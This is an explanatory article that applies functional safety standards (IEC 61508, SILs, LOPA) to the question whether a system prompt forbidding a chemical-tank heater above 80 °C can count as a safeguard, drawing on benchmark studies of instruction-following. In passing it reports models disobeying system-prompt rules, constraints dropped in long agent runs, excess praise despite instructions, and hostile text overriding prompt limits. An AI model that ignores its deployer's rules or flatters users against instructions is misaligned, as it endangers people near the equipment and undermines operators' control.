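# Can a prompt count as a safety control? Instruction-following judged by functional safety standards

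## What does functional safety ask of a safeguard, and what is a system prompt?

Functional safety is the engineering practice of deciding how dependable a protective function must be, and how its makers must build it, before anyone may rely on it to prevent harm. It began in process industries such as chemicals, and engineers now also apply it to machinery, railways, cars and medical equipment. A system prompt is text that a deployer places before a conversation to tell a language model how to behave. Functional safety becomes relevant to system prompts when someone connects a language model to dangerous equipment and uses the system prompt to tell the model what it must never do with that equipment.

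Suppose a chemical plant has a heated mixing tank. Operators type requests in ordinary English, and an assistant built on a language model turns them into commands for the tank's programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that opens the valves and turns the heater on and off. The liquid gives off flammable vapour if it gets too hot, so the system prompt includes an instruction never to switch the heater on when the tank is above 80 °C.

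The plant is imaginary, but its parts have precedents in published research. In *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface*, Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues (2025) gave language models three software tools for reading, overwriting and adjusting the variables of a Siemens PLC, with a system prompt that listed those variables. They then moved the setup to a working spray-coating machine. On their test rig, GPT-5 carried out 48 of 50 typed commands correctly. In one of its two mistakes, it left out a minus sign and raised a motor's speed by 10 instead of reducing it by 10. For the heater, Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, tested models on the command "Switch the heater on" for a mixing tank, which the models should have allowed at 40 °C and denied at 92 °C.

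### From a hazard to a safety integrity level

The main general standard for functional safety is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its second edition, from 2010, is still in force. Voting on a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists publication as expected in early 2027. A chemical plant would normally use IEC 61511, the version for the process industries. IEC (2016) describes its aim as a safety system that people can "confidently" entrust with reaching or keeping a safe state.

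Before choosing any safeguard, engineers list the equipment's hazards, meaning potential sources of harm, and the hazardous events that could follow, here a fire above an overheated tank. For each event they estimate the risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, stresses that this first estimate leaves out every safeguard because it is the reference point for what follows. The engineers compare this estimate with the tolerable risk, the level that people accept in a given context. The difference is the necessary risk reduction, which the safeguards together must provide.

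Some invented numbers show how this becomes a reliability figure. Suppose that with no safeguards the assistant would heat an already hot tank, and start a fire, once in ten years. Suppose also that the plant's owners and regulator accept such a fire once in 5,000 years. The safeguards must then make the fire 500 times rarer. Engineers call each occasion on which a safeguard has to act a demand, and the chance that it fails dangerously on such an occasion its probability of dangerous failure on demand (PFD). If one safeguard does all the work:

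PFD ≤ (1/5,000 per year) ÷ (1/10 per year) = 0.002

It may fail on no more than one demand in 500.

This figure applies to a safety function, which is meant to bring equipment to a safe state, or keep it there, in respect of a specific hazardous event. The safe state is the condition in which the hazard is under control. For the tank, that means the heater is off. Refusing a request can help maintain that state because it leaves the heater as it was. HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, points out that some processes need continued action to stay safe, such as emergency cooling. A safeguard that only declined to act would not protect anyone in those cases.

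IEC's basic guide to the standard (2004) separates two requirements for any safety function: what it must do, and how certain people must be that it will do it. The guide's example is a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. The first requirement is that lifting the cover by 5 mm cuts the motor's power and applies a brake, so that the blade stops within one second. The second is a safety integrity level (SIL), in this example SIL 2. A matching specification for the tank would require the heater to be off whenever the liquid is above 80 °C, and would set SIL 2 for that function.

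There are four such levels, and each is a band of failure rates. The measure is the PFD for functions that rarely have to act, and the frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH) for functions that act often or all the time.

| SIL | PFD, low demand | Equivalent risk reduction | PFH, high demand or continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 10 to 100 times | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ per hour |
| 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ per hour |
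| 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ per hour |

The invented heater figure of 0.002 falls within SIL 2. In years of continuous running, the hourly figures range from one dangerous failure in about 11 years, at the bottom of SIL 1, to one in about 114,000 years, at the top of SIL 4.

Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) explains when each of the two measures applies. A function is in low demand mode if demands come no more than once a year, and in high demand mode if they come more often. In continuous mode, the function keeps the equipment safe as part of normal operation. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?* gives the burner control of a furnace as an example of continuous mode, and the protection system of a chemical plant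 as one that acts only on demand. A shutdown valve that has to close once in ten years can sit broken for months without hurting anyone, so it is measured by the chance that it will be broken when it is needed. A burner control that breaks can cause an accident within minutes, so it is measured by how often it breaks.

The heater instruction could belong in either column, depending on how often the model would otherwise switch the heater on in a hot tank. If that would happen once in ten years, the instruction is a low-demand function. If operators ask for heat at the wrong moment every week, and the model would comply without the instruction, it is a high-demand function. In that case, the share of requests the model gets right does not give a SIL directly, because the SIL also depends on the number of requests per hour.

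A SIL also applies to a particular function in a particular plant. Fowler quotes a note in the standard that a SIL is not a label for a component, so strictly a language model cannot be "SIL 2". The function includes every part it depends on, from sensor to actuator. For the heater instruction, the parts are the thermometer, the software that copies its reading into the model's input, the model, the tool that passes the command on, and the relay.

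Fowler also faults safety analysts who study how often a function fails but neglect how much it would achieve if it never failed. This criticism applies to the heater instruction, which forbids the model to switch the heater on above 80 °C. Suppose an operator asks for heat at 75 °C, the model complies, and the temperature climbs past 80 °C with the heater still running. The model has followed the instruction, but the tank is overheating. Even a perfectly obedient model could therefore let the fire start this way, and no measurement of obedience would reveal the problem. When a safety function causes harm by acting wrongly, for instance at the wrong time, Fowler subtracts that harm from its benefit.

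### Random and systematic failure

Functional safety divides failures by their cause. A random failure is a hardware failure that happens at an unpredictable time because of wear or other physical degradation, as when the contacts of the heater relay weld together. A systematic failure comes from a fault in specification, design or use, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do. If an engineer types a limit of 180 °C instead of 80 °C, the safeguard will let the tank overheat every time, even if all its parts are new.

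This distinction determines which evidence is useful. Makers can observe thousands of identical relays, work out how often they fail and calculate a PFD. Fitting two relays in series also reduces the risk, since both are unlikely to weld shut at once. Duplication does little against a wrong limit, because both copies contain it. Bell, a former chair of the IEC's working group on functional safety, called failures with systematic and common causes the limiting factor on what safety systems can achieve. That was in the 1990s, when computers were replacing hardwired circuits in safety functions. Standards address such faults mainly through rules on how people specify, build, check and change the system, and they rate the result as the element's systematic capability.

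Disregarding an instruction is a systematic failure. The computers that run the model can break at random like any others, but the sentence about 80 °C does not wear out. If a working model switches the heater on regardless, the cause lies in its training, the wording of the prompt or the situation, and it remains until somebody changes one of them.

Language model failures fit the systematic category slightly awkwardly, however. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of an international technical report, repeats the IEC's definition, under which a systematic failure relates "in a deterministic way to a certain cause". Language models usually choose their words partly by chance. Taukoor and colleagues sent identical inputs to the same models several times, and some models allowed a command on one call and denied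 it on another. Under the same conditions, such a model has the same probability of failure but may not fail every time. Its failures can look like random failures in a log, but they can't be treated as wear, and a failure rate measured under one set of conditions may not hold under another.

### Where an instruction stands among safeguards

Engineers do not choose freely among ways of reducing a risk. Bureau of Indian Standards gives the order of priority that IEC 61508 recognises as good practice:

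1. inherently safe design
2. guards and protective devices
3. information for end users

For the tank, the first step might be a heater too weak to bring the liquid to a dangerous temperature, the second a device that cuts the heater's power at 80 °C, and the third a warning in the operating manual. Functional safety belongs to the second step because it concerns devices that must work correctly at the moment of danger. The IEC's guide makes the same distinction for an electric motor. A sensor that cuts the power before the windings overheat is an example of functional safety, but insulation that withstands the heat is not, though it may protect against the same hazard.

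A system prompt is hard to place in this order. It resembles the third step, a written warning, in form, except that a machine reads it. But a deployer who relies on it to keep the heater off is using it as a protective device, so the tests of the second step apply, and these are much stricter than those a manual has to pass.

### How a system prompt acts on a model

A language model receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and calculates the probability of each possible next token. The software around the model assembles that sequence. In the plant, the sequence would contain the system prompt (including the line about the heater), the conversation so far, the operator's request and any readings that the tools have fetched. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) treats all of these as messages with different levels of privilege, and adds that no message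 is inherently an instruction or data. An email is material to report when the user wants a summary, but in another context the model may take it as an instruction.

A system prompt affects what a model does because training made the model likely to follow it. Developers teach models an "instruction hierarchy", which *IH-Benchmark* (2026) describes as determining which instruction prevails when sources of different priority conflict. Usually the system prompt outranks the user, and the user outranks text returned by tools. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), providers train this ranking into the model because constraints in a prompt are neither stable nor guaranteed to hold against hostile text. Ordinary training data also makes models more likely to follow the system prompt, since the assistant does so in most recorded conversations.

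Researchers have tried to give the ranking a firmer footing inside the model. In *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), they took an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added special markers for the start and end of text at each of five priority levels. They also changed the numbers that represent each token on its way into the network:

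final embedding = token embedding + level embedding

An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token. After this change, the word "heater" enters the network with slightly different numbers in a system prompt than in a user's message. This makes it harder for the model to mistake where a text came from. But the level is still a feature of the input, and the model has to learn in training how to respond to it.

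An operator might type "warm up the tank" when the liquid is at 92 °C. The model either refuses or produces a short piece of structured text that names the heater and the value "on". If it produces the text, the surrounding software reads it and sends the command to the PLC. Two small programs did this job on the spray-coating machine of Hofmann and colleagues, and Taukoor and colleagues remark that the design has no safety check between model and controller. No component in such a chain compares the command with the sentence about 80 °C, which only changes the probabilities of the model's output.

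An interlock, by contrast, is a fixed rule in a controller or in the wiring that blocks an action while a condition holds. HSE distinguishes interlocks, which stop an operator or a control system from taking an action that could start a hazard, from trips, which detect that the plant has already left its safe limits and bring it back. The tank needs both, and a few lines of PLC program can supply them. The program compares the thermometer reading with 80 °C and, above that, refuses any command to switch the heater on and cuts its power if it is already running. The comparison doesn't depend on the operator's wording or the model's reading of it. Interlocks also fail, because a sensor sticks, a limit is wrong, or a technician bypasses them for maintenance and forgets, but engineers can list these kinds of failure in advance.

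Taukoor and colleagues compared the two using 15 pairs of cases. Each pair had the same command in two machine states, one where it was safe and one where it was unsafe, and a model scored a point only if it got both right. Given the text of the command, with or without the safety rules, none of four models could reliably tell the paired cases apart, because the input left out the machine's state, such as its temperature, and so was identical for both cases. When the researchers added the current state to the input, the models scored 13, 11, 4 and 0 out of 15. A simple program that applied the rules directly scored 15.

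The researchers themselves caution that the program was almost certain to do well on that last score, because the same rules had supplied the expected answers. The four models were also small and far weaker than the strongest of late 2026, so their scores are little evidence of what those can do. Only the first part of the result does not depend on the model. An instruction about temperature is useless unless the model's input includes a current temperature, and a prompt cannot make that happen.

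Software outside the model can restrict it without being an interlock on the tank. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) describes an assistant for PLC programmers with four levels of access to tools. At the lowest level it can only produce text, and at the highest an engineer must explicitly confirm before anything goes to the PLC. A deployer could also write both restrictions into a system prompt, but when software withholds the tools, the assistant cannot reach the machine, whatever text it produces.

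### A useful instruction and a creditable safeguard

The heater line is still useful. A model given the line will probably refuse many bad requests that it would otherwise have carried out, and a plant with the line is very likely safer than the same plant without it. Functional safety allows for such helpful measures. HSE's guidance says that alarm systems are not normally safety related, although they help operators deal with trouble before the protective systems have to act. But a claim that alarm and operator together will fail less than once in ten demands makes them a safety-related system, which needs a SIL. The technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted has a comparable category for AI that clearly reduces risk further but whose failure is not critical to reaching an acceptable level of risk.

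The stronger claim is called credit, which is the risk reduction that a safety analysis allows engineers to claim for a safeguard. The more credit they give one safeguard, the less risk reduction they require from the others. In the earlier tank example, fires had to become 500 times rarer. Suppose that the prompt actually fails on half of all demands, independently of everything else, so that it prevents half of the remaining fires whether or not it gets credit. If the engineers gave it no credit, they fitted an interlock good for the full factor of 500, and a fire comes once in 10,000 years, half as often as the target allows. If they credited the prompt with a factor of 10, they needed a factor of only 50 from the interlock and may have bought a cheaper one. A fire then comes once in 1,000 years, five times as often as the target allows.

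Evidence that an instruction makes a dangerous action rarer is not enough to include that instruction in a safety calculation with a stated probability of failure. There can be plenty of evidence for the first claim and almost none for the second. The second requires a number and grounds for trusting it under the conditions of the actual plant. It also requires a development process that guards against systematic faults, and a design that meets the standard's architectural constraints, which limit what can be claimed however good the calculated figures are. According to the IEC, a control system that carries out a safety function becomes a safety-related system, so a plant that relied on one instruction about a heater as a safety function would have to show that the whole assistant meets these requirements.

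## How reliable would instruction-following have to be?

Process engineers often work out the SIL of a safety function with layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which several chemical companies developed in the 1990s. To estimate how often an accident would happen, they take the frequency of an event that could lead to it and multiply by the PFD of each protection layer. A protection layer is a safeguard that can stop the accident sequence and that the analysis counts separately. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) describes LOPA as an order-of-magnitude estimate, valid only if analysts follow strict rules. Bridges and Dowell were the first LOPA textbook's principal authors.

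### A target for the heater instruction

The fire in the earlier example had one safeguard against it, but real plants usually have several. Suppose now that the tank is closed. Overheating raises the vapour pressure inside until the tank bursts, unless a relief valve opens and lets the vapour out. The inputs are again invented:

- The plant's owners and regulator tolerate a burst once in 100,000 years, or 10⁻⁵ a year.
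- Dangerous requests come 0.5 times a year.
- The relief valve has a PFD of 0.01.

A request is dangerous if an operator asks for heat when the tank is already too hot and the model would comply if the system prompt did not forbid it. Each dangerous request counts as one demand on the instruction. The calculation pessimistically assumes that the tank bursts whenever the heater comes on and the valve sticks.

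With the valve alone, the tank would burst 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 times a year, or once in 200 years. As the last step, *Applying the Latest Standard for Functional Safety* (Foord, Gulland and colleagues, 2004) divides the tolerable frequency by the frequency that remains after all the other layers.

PFD ≤ 10⁻⁵ ÷ (0.5 × 0.01) = 0.002

An exercise in *The Safety Critical Systems Handbook* has a process that fails once in 20 years, a one-in-ten chance that the failure kills someone, and a tolerable risk of 10⁻⁵ deaths a year. The limit is then one failure in 500 demands, or SIL 2, the same as in the earlier example.

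Few functions need SIL 2, although the scale goes up to 4. Foord and colleagues describe a fairly typical offshore gas platform with 300 functions, of which 281 needed no SIL at all, 18 needed SIL 1, one needed SIL 2 and none needed more. The heater instruction would need the same SIL as the most demanding function on that platform.

The target also depends on equipment unrelated to the model. Plants often fit hand-operated valves on either side of a relief valve so that technicians can isolate it for maintenance. If someone leaves one of them closed, the relief valve can't protect the tank. According to Bridges and colleagues, several companies found that this had happened to between 1% and 4% of their relief valves, even where the hand valve was tagged as sealed open. An industry committee therefore set the PFD of such a relief valve at 0.1 until the site proves that it does better. With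 0.1 in place of 0.01, the instruction needs a PFD of 0.0002, which is SIL 3.

The 0.002 failure probability also has to cover the whole function, not only the model. If the thermometer and the relay together fail on one demand in 1,000, that accounts for half of it, and the model may disobey the instruction on only one dangerous request in 1,000. The calculations below allot the full 0.002 to the model. They also assume that the valve and the instruction fail independently, because LOPA can't multiply their failure probabilities otherwise. That assumption is plausible for a spring-loaded valve and a language model, but much less so for two safeguards that both depend on the model.

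### From two years to two days between demands

Now suppose that the assistant becomes popular and dangerous requests rise from 0.5 to 200 a year. The tolerable frequency of a burst is still 10⁻⁵ a year, and the valve still stops 99 out of 100 bursts. The instruction may therefore fail 10⁻⁵ ÷ 0.01 = 10⁻³ times a year, or once in 1,000 years, however many requests there are. Because the instruction now acts far more than once a year, the hourly measure applies. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, which is in SIL 2 but close to the 10⁻⁷ boundary with SIL 3.

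If a system may fail at most 10⁻³ times a year and receives 200 requests in that time, each answer can have a failure probability of at most 5 × 10⁻⁶, or one failure in 200,000 requests.

| | 0.5 dangerous requests a year | 200 dangerous requests a year |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable failures per year | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| Tolerable failures per hour | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Tolerable failure probability per request | 0.002 | 0.000005 |
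| Failures per year if the model complies 99% of the time | 0.005 | 2 |
| Excess over the tolerable frequency | 5 times | 2,000 times |

A model that follows its instructions on 99% of dangerous requests is therefore not far from the target in the quiet plant. In the busy plant, it would switch on the heater in an overheated tank twice a year. With the relief valve as a backup, the tank would burst about once every 50 years.

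A relay, by contrast, can break whether or not anyone is asking for heat, and it stays broken until somebody notices. Foord and colleagues describe a device that breaks on average once in 50 years and guards against two hazards. One hazard arises 25 times a year, so a break soon leads to an accident, and the device achieves only SIL 1 against it. The other arises once in ten years, and the same device reaches SIL 3 against it, because the frequent hazard reveals a break within about two weeks, long before the rare one is likely to arise.

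Frequent demands do not help an instruction in this way, because it has no hidden fault that persists between requests until one reveals it. Each dangerous request is another chance for the model to disobey, so the expected number of failures per year is the number of dangerous requests multiplied by the probability of failure on each.

### Average compliance and dangerous demands

These calculations have to use the compliance rate on dangerous requests, not on all requests. Suppose the assistant in the busy plant handles 20,000 requests a year, of which 200 are dangerous. The other 19,800 ask for a pump speed or a valve position, and the heater instruction doesn't apply to them. If the assistant fails on half of the dangerous requests, it makes 100 dangerous mistakes a year, but its overall compliance rate is still 99.5%. If it ignored the heater instruction completely, its overall rate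 would be 99%.

Averages over several instructions can mislead in the same way. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave models some rules that required something and others that forbade something. In one model, compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73% to 33% as the session went on, while the model always included a required reference number. Averaging the two rules at the later point would give about 67%, twice the compliance rate for the ban. The heater instruction is also a prohibition, but Gamage tested only formatting rules, and one of the four models with comparable data showed almost no decline.

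Even among dangerous requests, some are harder than others, so the mix matters. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, takes the standard formula from software reliability, which weights each failure by how often the situation arises:

PFD = Σ P(x) × F(x)

Here x is a kind of dangerous request, P(x) is its share of all dangerous requests, and F(x) is the probability that the system fails on it. The shares make up the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the situations a system will encounter in use. F(x) is either 0 or 1 for conventional software, but it can be anywhere between them for a language model whose output is partly random.

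Suppose the model fails on 0.1% of plain requests such as "switch the heater on", but on 5% of vague ones such as "get this batch back on schedule". In a plant where a tenth of the dangerous requests are vague, the PFD is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059, three times the SIL 2 target worked out above. With the same model and prompt in a plant where only one in a hundred is vague, the PFD is about 0.0015, which meets the target. A published benchmark score could overstate or understate the model's reliability in a given plant, because its questions may be easier or harder than the operators' requests.

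Some safety engineers would object to giving an instruction a PFD. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that software failures are systematic, and that measuring them as if they were random is infeasible and draws attention away from the design faults that cause them. Zhao agrees that software does not wear out, but says its failures still need probabilities because nobody knows in advance which inputs will trigger a fault or how often they will arrive. Both points hold for the heater instruction. The 0.002 requirement makes sense for one plant, with its own operators and pattern of requests, but even if the model met it, engineers would still need to find out why the model sometimes disobeys.

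### How failures add up over a long task

So far each request has stood alone. An assistant that works as an agent might instead run a whole batch overnight, reading temperatures and adjusting the heater as it goes. If it meets n moments at which it could dangerously switch the heater on, and fails at each with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

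| Dangerous moments in the task (n) | p = 0.01 | p = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 10% | 2% |
| 100 | 63% | 18% |
| 500 | 99% | 63% |

With p = 0.01, at least one failure becomes more likely than not after 69 dangerous moments. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same threshold as an illustration. With p = 0.002, it takes 347 moments. For a task with 100 dangerous moments to have only a 0.002 chance of failure, p would have to be about 0.00002. Only dangerous moments count towards n, so an agent that takes 1,000 steps but could overheat the tank at three of them has an n of 3.

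The formula assumes that p stays the same throughout and that one failure does not affect the chance of another. Neither is safe to assume with language models. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives a more general version:

chance of no failure = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λₙ)

Each λ is the chance of a failure at that moment, given that none has come before. This version holds whether or not the moments are independent, but using it requires finding the value of each λ.

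The probability of failure, p, may rise during a task. *SEQUOR* (2026), a test of how well models keep to users' constraints, found that adherence declined substantially over the course of conversations. When the record of a task gets too long, the surrounding software may also compress it into a summary. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) warns that this summary can drop safety constraints because they seem irrelevant until they are violated. If the line about 80 °C disappears at step 300, the instruction gives no protection from then on, and a calculation that used the value of p from the start of the task would be far too optimistic.

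Failures can also cluster, in which case the formula overestimates how many tasks go wrong. Suppose the wording of one task in a hundred leads the model to misread the heater rule and fail at every dangerous moment, while in the other 99 tasks it never fails. The average p is still 0.01, but a task with 100 dangerous moments now has a 1% chance of going wrong instead of 63%. The total number of failures is the same, but they occur in fewer tasks, so if the first failure in a task bursts the tank, there are far fewer accidents.

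Real agents' errors cluster to some extent. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 agent runs on programming, computer-use and science tasks. A wrong step made the next one roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models chains of 20 linked tasks in simulated business software. If the tasks had failed independently, the models would have completed 41% of the chains, but they completed 74%. Part of the gap probably comes from the grading, which did not check every intermediate task.

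These experiments counted ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong command or a missing field, not violations of a safety rule. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that there are few direct measurements of dependence between steps in deployed agents. For the overnight batch, the formula gives a reasonable first estimate, but an engineer could not rely on it as a worst case, because the true figure would be higher if p rose.

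### Who decides how much risk is tolerable

All of these targets depend on the tolerable frequency of 10⁻⁵ a year, which cannot be determined by measuring the model. Foord and colleagues give an example in which events that could kill up to three people must stay below 3 × 10⁻⁶ a year. At that limit, the instruction in the quiet plant would need a PFD of 0.0006, which is SIL 3.

In some industries a public authority sets the limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the US aviation rule that failures which prevent continued safe flight should have a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 10⁻⁶ is broadly acceptable. Chemical companies have more freedom. In one of Foord and colleagues' examples, a study team worked with an upper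 limit of 10⁻³ a year for the most exposed worker's risk of death, and a level of 10⁻⁶ below which the risk needed no further reduction. The team then chose 10⁻⁷ as its own target for an explosion.

AI developers mostly do not state such numbers. Their safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle severe risks, usually rely on capability thresholds. These are levels of ability, for instance at helping someone build a biological weapon, that trigger extra safeguards. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), both of the AI Now Institute, argue that developers have in this way replaced established risk thresholds with weaker ones of their own. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, who held that in a democracy technologists should calculate risks and society should decide which are acceptable. Khlaaf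 and Myers West accuse AI developers of taking over that decision and using an arms race with China to justify it. Their main concern is military use, but they expect lower standards to spread to civilian infrastructure.

Later work supports much of the description. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) found that companies had set their thresholds ad hoc, with little justification, and that outsiders often could not compare or audit them. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to these frameworks, quotes a startlingly high limit from an earlier version of xAI's framework, under which a model could be deployed if its dishonesty rate on a benchmark was below 50%. xAI later replaced this with a general commitment to assess each risk with a margin of security.

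It is harder to show that the AI thresholds are looser, because a capability threshold is not a probability of harm and can't be compared directly with a figure such as 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour. Even xAI's figure measured lying on a test, not deaths or explosions. The evidence does show that the AI thresholds usually lack a stated tolerable risk. That is a serious criticism in itself, because without one nobody can work out how good a safeguard has to be.

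The developers do not appear to have published a direct reply, but they could point out that aviation and nuclear power have decades of records on equipment failures, while no such records exist for AI-assisted biological attacks. Anterola and colleagues, who want numerical limits, tried to derive them by multiplying the number of attempted attacks by the chance of success and the harm from each. They obtained estimates for cyberattacks, largely from their own assumptions, but concluded that the evidence on biological weapons was too thin to support a figure. Thin evidence is a better excuse for lacking a precise risk estimate than for lacking a limit, because a society can decide how many deaths it will accept before anyone knows how to predict them. According to Anterola and colleagues, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that contributes to more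 than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars in damage. These definitions set a threshold for severity but not for how often such harm would be tolerable.

Some developers instead measure risk against a baseline, such as human performance or a competitor's model. A plant owner might argue that the assistant only has to make fewer mistakes than the operators did. There is precedent for this idea in European transport regulation, which requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. But Ziosi and colleagues warn that when the baseline keeps moving, total risk can rise unnoticed. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a baseline altogether, arguing that AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do.

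Most of this dispute is irrelevant to the tank. A framework about biological weapons doesn't set a tolerable frequency for a burst vessel, and a burst is just as dangerous to people nearby whether a language model or a faulty switch turned the heater on. The plant already had a limit on how often the vessel may burst before anyone connected an assistant to it, and the instruction has to meet its share of that limit.

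## How reliably do current models follow instructions?

SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, allows at most one dangerous failure in ten demands. The heater instruction needed to meet SIL 2, which is at least ten times stricter. Researchers have measured how often language models fail to follow instructions in settings from essay formatting to airline refunds, and the rates range from about 2% to well over half.

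Comparing these benchmark rates with the limit of one in ten gives only a rough idea of how far models are from it, because none of the rates is a PFD. A PFD counts only the occasions on which one plant's safety function had to act. Researchers choose the tasks in a benchmark, and many of them may give the model no reason to break the rule.

### One request in ten versions

IFEval, a standard test of instruction-following, has 541 prompts with formatting rules that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. GPT-5 followed all the rules in 95.9% of the prompts. The 4.1% failure rate would fall within SIL 1 if it were a PFD, but it measures formatting mistakes on a fixed list of prompts.

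To find out whether such scores survive small changes to a request, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tested 46 models. They used a language model to write nine variants of each prompt. Three reworded it, three added another formatting rule that did not conflict with the first, and three changed a detail, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". A second automated check removed faulty variants. Their measure, reliable@10, gives a model credit for a prompt only if it passes the original and all nine variants:

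reliable@10 = (prompts for which all ten versions pass) ÷ 541

GPT-5 had the highest score, 78.4%. The best open model, Llama 3.3 70B, fell from 92.1% on the original prompts to 71.0%, and the weakest, Qwen3-0.6B, fell from 58.0% to 22.2%. Rewording alone lowered scores the least. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rewordings for 90.4% of prompts, compared with 88.7% when a detail changed and 86.5% when there was an extra rule.

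Reliability also varied with the type of rule. Bans on particular words are among the rules in the test most similar to the heater instruction, since both forbid something. GPT-5 obeyed these bans 97.3% of the time, but it obeyed them in all ten versions of only 75.0% of the prompts.

The 78.4% means that for 21.6% of the prompts, GPT-5 failed on at least one of the ten versions. The share of individual answers that failed could be as low as 2.2%. Even a rate that low would be little reassurance in the plant, because operators tend to repeat the same phrasing. If one operator's usual way of asking for heat is a version that the model fails on, the instruction could fail on nearly every dangerous request from that operator. A single benchmark rate, or a PFD derived from it, would not show this.

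Chance explains only part of the loss. When Dong and colleagues sent Llama 3.3 70B the same prompt ten times with randomness switched on, it passed all ten times for 85.6% of prompts. When they sent ten different versions of each prompt instead, it passed all ten for 71.0%.

A system prompt telling the model to follow its instructions carefully brought no improvement in the several models the researchers tested. Some system prompts that gave the model a persona lowered reliable@10 by up to 8.2%.

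Results improved much more when a model wrote several answers and a program selected one that satisfied the rules. With three attempts per prompt, the small Qwen3-4B overtook Llama 3.3 70B. This method needs a program that can recognise a correct answer. For the heater, that program would have to compare the command with the temperature, which an interlock already does.

### Standing instructions over a long job

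The model has to follow the heater instruction all day, including while it handles requests unrelated to heating. Coding agents work under similar conditions, because they read a file of project rules at the start of a session and are supposed to follow it throughout. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) put a simple rule in that file, requiring every new or changed function (a self-contained block of code) to begin with the comment "// @tracked". A program checked 16,050 functions from 1,650 sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code.

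Without the file, the models wrote the comment in none of 1,669 functions. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 included the comment in 60% to 68% of functions in the main comparisons, so it failed at least 32% of the time, more than three times the SIL 1 limit. This failure rate is not a PFD either, because a missing comment is harmless and the count includes every function, however easy. But the rule was so simple that misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the failures.

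McMillan also tested some common advice on writing such files. Four factors made no detectable difference: the file's length (from 25 to 500 lines), the rule's position in it, the number of files, and a contradictory rule in a second file. The evidence is strongest for length and contradiction. For position and number of files, the study ruled out only effects larger than about six percentage points. A deployer therefore has little reason to expect that moving the line about 80 °C to the top of the prompt would make the model follow it much more reliably.

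The task made a much larger difference. Sonnet 4.6 complied in 84.4% of functions when it built a button and in 45.1% when it reworked an existing sidebar. The odds of compliance also fell by about 5.6% with each further function in a session, and much of the fall came in the first three or four. McMillan noticed this decline only during the analysis, and one of the three longer tasks showed no steady trend. In Gamage's tests, described earlier, compliance with bans fell over a session while compliance with a required item held steady. In McMillan's tests, compliance with a required item fell, so it seems that compliance with either kind of rule can decline.

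The newer Claude Opus 4.7 reached 82.0%, a failure rate of 18%. It ran on a later version of Claude Code that changed how the model reasoned before answering, so the improvement may not be due to the model alone. The 82.0% excludes the 38 of 150 sessions in which the model asked a question instead of writing code.

### Countable rules and rules about manner

A system prompt can forbid a specific command or ask for general caution, and models may follow one kind of instruction much more reliably than the other. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) audited an agent that had talked with people about their careers in a randomised trial and ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They classified all 17,930 turns using language models whose labels they had tested against those of human coders.

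The trial had two stages with different system prompts. The second prompt limited replies to one or two sentences, and 72% of replies kept to the limit. Scripted endings appeared in 98% of sessions. The same prompt included instructions not to be overly agreeable and to ask gently challenging questions. The agent still praised or reassured people in 51.7% of its turns, although a good part of this was brief openers such as "Great". It challenged people in about 1% of turns, just as rarely as under the first prompt, which did not mention challenge.

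Nepal and colleagues call the first kind of rule countable and the second dispositional. The heater instruction is countable because anyone with a log of temperatures and commands can check whether the model followed it. A line such as "always put safety first" is dispositional, and a model could fail to follow it for months without leaving an obvious trace.

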